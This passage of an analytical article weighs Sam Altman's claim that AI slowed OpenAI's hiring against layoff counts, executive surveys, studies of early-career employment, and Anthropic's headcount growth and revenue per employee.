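In a December 2025 survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by Resume.org, 59% said they emphasised AI when announcing layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble, according to People Managing People. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced any roles. The survey is weak evidence, since AI can reduce the need for staff without fully replacing a role, but the 59% figure is somewhat more believable because those managers were admitting something unflattering.

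Companies can also have political reasons for crediting AI. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab research centre, told the Guardian that some may avoid blaming tariffs because they fear the political consequences, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*.

A company that sells AI can both reassure investors and advertise its product by crediting AI for hiring less, as Larkspur would if it said its own software now answers its customers' emails. When Anthropic reported in October 2026 that AI had reduced its hiring of junior technical staff, researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned its motives because it was about to sell shares to the public (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026)). Altman had both motives in January, when he was seeking investment and speaking to an audience of customers.

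But a company with both motives can still be telling the truth. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, said it had cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to 5,000 because agents now did much of the work. One of the economists the Guardian interviewed found this plausible, because answering customers' questions is close to what AI can already do.

### What Altman said about other companies

Altman made his remark to the television channel CNBC-TV18 at a summit in India in February. He said he didn't know the exact percentage, but that some people were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", while AI was also causing "some real displacement". *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Altman expected AI's effect on jobs to become "palpable" over the next few years, and people to find new kinds of work.

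Altman went further on 11 March, at an infrastructure conference in Washington. "Almost every company that does layoffs is blaming AI", he said, whether or not AI was really the cause. He was complaining about AI's bad reputation, and also objected that data centres were being blamed for higher electricity prices. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he also described new startups that deliberately kept their headcount small and spent their money on computing. Ten days later the Financial Times reported OpenAI's plan to reach 8,000 employees.

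Altman didn't contradict himself, because he was talking about layoffs and OpenAI wasn't laying people off. But his test, whether a company would have done the same thing without AI, casts doubt on his own announcement. OpenAI's percentage growth was already falling before he credited AI with anything, and hardly any company can keep tripling its staff for long. If he meant percentage growth, it would probably have slowed without AI.

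### Why layoff counts say little about hiring

The most widely quoted numbers come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find work and counts job cuts American employers announce. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI, or 4.5% of the total, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions, according to Rogelberg (2026), *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*.

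The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) reported that job cuts attributed to AI had reached 112,000 for the year by mid-August 2026. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gave almost the same total two months later, so either the surge had stopped or the later article used an old count.

Challenger records the reason each employer gives, so its numbers measure how often companies blame AI. The numbers could rise because AI replaced more people or because more companies used it as an excuse. They also leave out jobs that a company decides not to create, so even halving OpenAI's hiring plans would not have added to the count.

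In an August 2026 essay for Fortune, a researcher described comparing hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years. As companies announced more AI investments, they also announced more job cuts that they attributed to AI. The researcher says this is because managers were under pressure to show a return on what they had spent. That may be right, but investments and cuts would also rise together if AI were getting better at the work.

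### Surveys of executives and workers

In a study published in February 2026 by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, nearly 90% of several thousand executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia said AI had not affected employment at their companies in the three years after ChatGPT came out. Executives have less reason to impress investors when they answer a researcher's questions than when they announce layoffs.

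Employment data gave similar results. The Yale Budget Lab used the US government's monthly survey of households to compare jobs by how much of their work AI could do. Up to March 2026, it found no significant differences in how fast the mix of occupations was changing or in how long people stayed unemployed.

Both studies give some reason to doubt a typical company that credits AI for its smaller workforce. They are much weaker evidence about OpenAI, because its engineers had better AI tools than almost anyone and used them constantly. A few thousand jobs at one company would also be too few to show up in national statistics.

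Two surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey offer the best comparison for a forecast like Altman's. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents in the first survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next survey, about a year later, 14% said it had. If the two groups of respondents were similar, fewer than half of those predictions came true.

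Many companies also cut staff before they know whether AI works. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of the companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported cutting staff, whether or not the technology was paying off, according to Fortune (2026). Executives who credit AI for such cuts may sincerely believe it works and be mistaken.

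### The jobs companies decide not to create

In the study closest to Altman's claim, Anthropic interviewed people at 58 of its American business customers. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, which is almost exactly what Altman said OpenAI would do. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

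One of these companies had an AI agent check documents against its approval rules, and the company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Its explanation is easy to believe because the agent does a specific job that the new reviewers would have done, whereas Altman didn't name a job like that at OpenAI.

Anthropic interviewed its own customers about the kind of product it sells, and Neely calls the result "a signal rather than a census". Companies that pay for AI are more likely to have found a use for it, so the two-thirds figure is too high for companies in general. But it may be a better guide to OpenAI than the survey in which nearly 90% of executives saw no effect.

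Other evidence suggests that AI has affected young workers most. Rogelberg reports that Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment of most experienced workers held steady or grew. According to TechInformed, Anthropic's economists found tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, but no systematic rise in unemployment.

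Companies that use AI heavily can still add staff, though. Employment at the companies that used AI most rose by around 10% in their first two years with it, according to *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)* (Hale, 2026). Companies that are growing anyway may be quicker to buy AI, so AI didn't necessarily cause the increase.

### Anthropic had similar tools and hired faster

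Anthropic's headcount grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which relies on the company's filing for its share sale. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives an outside estimate of 4,747 for June, which fits that count. If AI had let laboratories manage with fewer new employees, Anthropic should have slowed its hiring too.

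| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Employees at the end of 2024 | about 2,200 | about 940 |
| Latest count or estimate | perhaps 5,700 (July 2026) | about 5,300 (September 2026) |
| Growth since the end of 2024 | 2.6 times | 5.6 times |
| Operating loss in 2025 | $20.9 billion | more than $8 billion |
| Cash flow in early 2026 | −$3.7 billion (three months) | +$3.9 billion (six months) |

The figure for Anthropic's 2025 loss comes from *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), and the figure for its cash flow comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion. So Anthropic had made enormous spending commitments too, but by 2026 it could more easily afford both chips and people.

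The comparison with Anthropic suggests that AI alone wasn't enough to slow a leading laboratory's hiring. It doesn't show that OpenAI was short of money, because Anthropic was winning customers faster and had more reason to grow.

Larger companies are harder to compare, since most of their employees don't work on AI models. According to Cutter's *Big Companies Are Starting to Hire Again, Defying Predictions of AI Wipeout* (2026), Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in July 2026 that it planned to hire. Capacity (2026) lists Meta among the companies that had announced job cuts by February. Both companies build their own AI and earn large profits, so neither access to AI nor profit determines whether a company expands.

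AI did seem to change whom Anthropic hired, however. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) used the company's own records and found that juniors made up a smaller share of its technical hires as AI agents did more of the work. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), that share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, and job advertisements for juniors fell especially sharply after December 2025.

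Anthropic was noticing what Altman said he expected at about the same time, which supports his account. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Anthropic's core technical teams began discussing in January 2026, the month of the town hall, whether they still needed as many juniors. In an internal survey that April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

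The number of junior hires may not have fallen along with their share, though. Anthropic tripled in size in the year to autumn 2026, so it must have had nearly 1,800 employees a year earlier. That implies it added about 90 people a month for most of 2025 and nearly 300 a month over the following year. If technical hiring rose in proportion, 9% of the later hires would be about as many juniors as 27% of the earlier ones.

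Anthropic also had other reasons to prefer experienced people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had slowed hiring to maintain quality and was focusing on senior recruits, according to Contrary Research. This was before coding agents were very useful. That policy doesn't easily explain why the junior share kept falling after early 2025, but it shows that an AI company may slow hiring for reasons unrelated to AI or money.

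### How growing sales can hide the effect of AI

Anthropic's rapid hiring doesn't rule out a large effect of AI on productivity, because its work was growing too. If a laboratory triples its staff in a year, its work may have grown sixfold while AI doubled what each employee could do, or its work may have tripled while AI helped nobody. An outsider who sees only the headcount can't tell which happened.

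Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the year to September 2026. At the earlier ratio, it would have needed about 25,000 employees for the same revenue, almost five times as many as it had. Crediting AI tools with the other 20,000 would be a mistake, because when customers use a model ten times as much, its supplier needs more chips but not ten times as many engineers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on staff.

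OpenAI's revenue per employee is just as hard to interpret, so evidence from individual teams is more useful. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Following the same people avoids mistaking a change in the workforce for an effect of AI. But their measures of output, such as the amount of code, have the same weakness as OpenAI's count of accepted changes.

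### How much Altman's word is worth

Altman had good reason to credit AI whatever his motive for slowing hiring, so his remark is only weak evidence that AI was the reason. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader who hadn't heard the remark would put the chance that AI was OpenAI's main reason at 40%. If Altman would credit AI 90% of the time when it was the main reason and 60% of the time when it wasn't, his remark should raise that chance to 50%. If the 60% were 80% instead, the chance would rise only to 43%.

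Anthropic's experience makes it more likely that Altman really expected to need fewer programmers of some kinds, especially juniors. But Anthropic tripled its staff while using similar tools, which makes it less likely that AI alone would have slowed OpenAI's total hiring. A count of OpenAI's junior hires before and after January 2026 would test what he said much better than its total headcount, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one.
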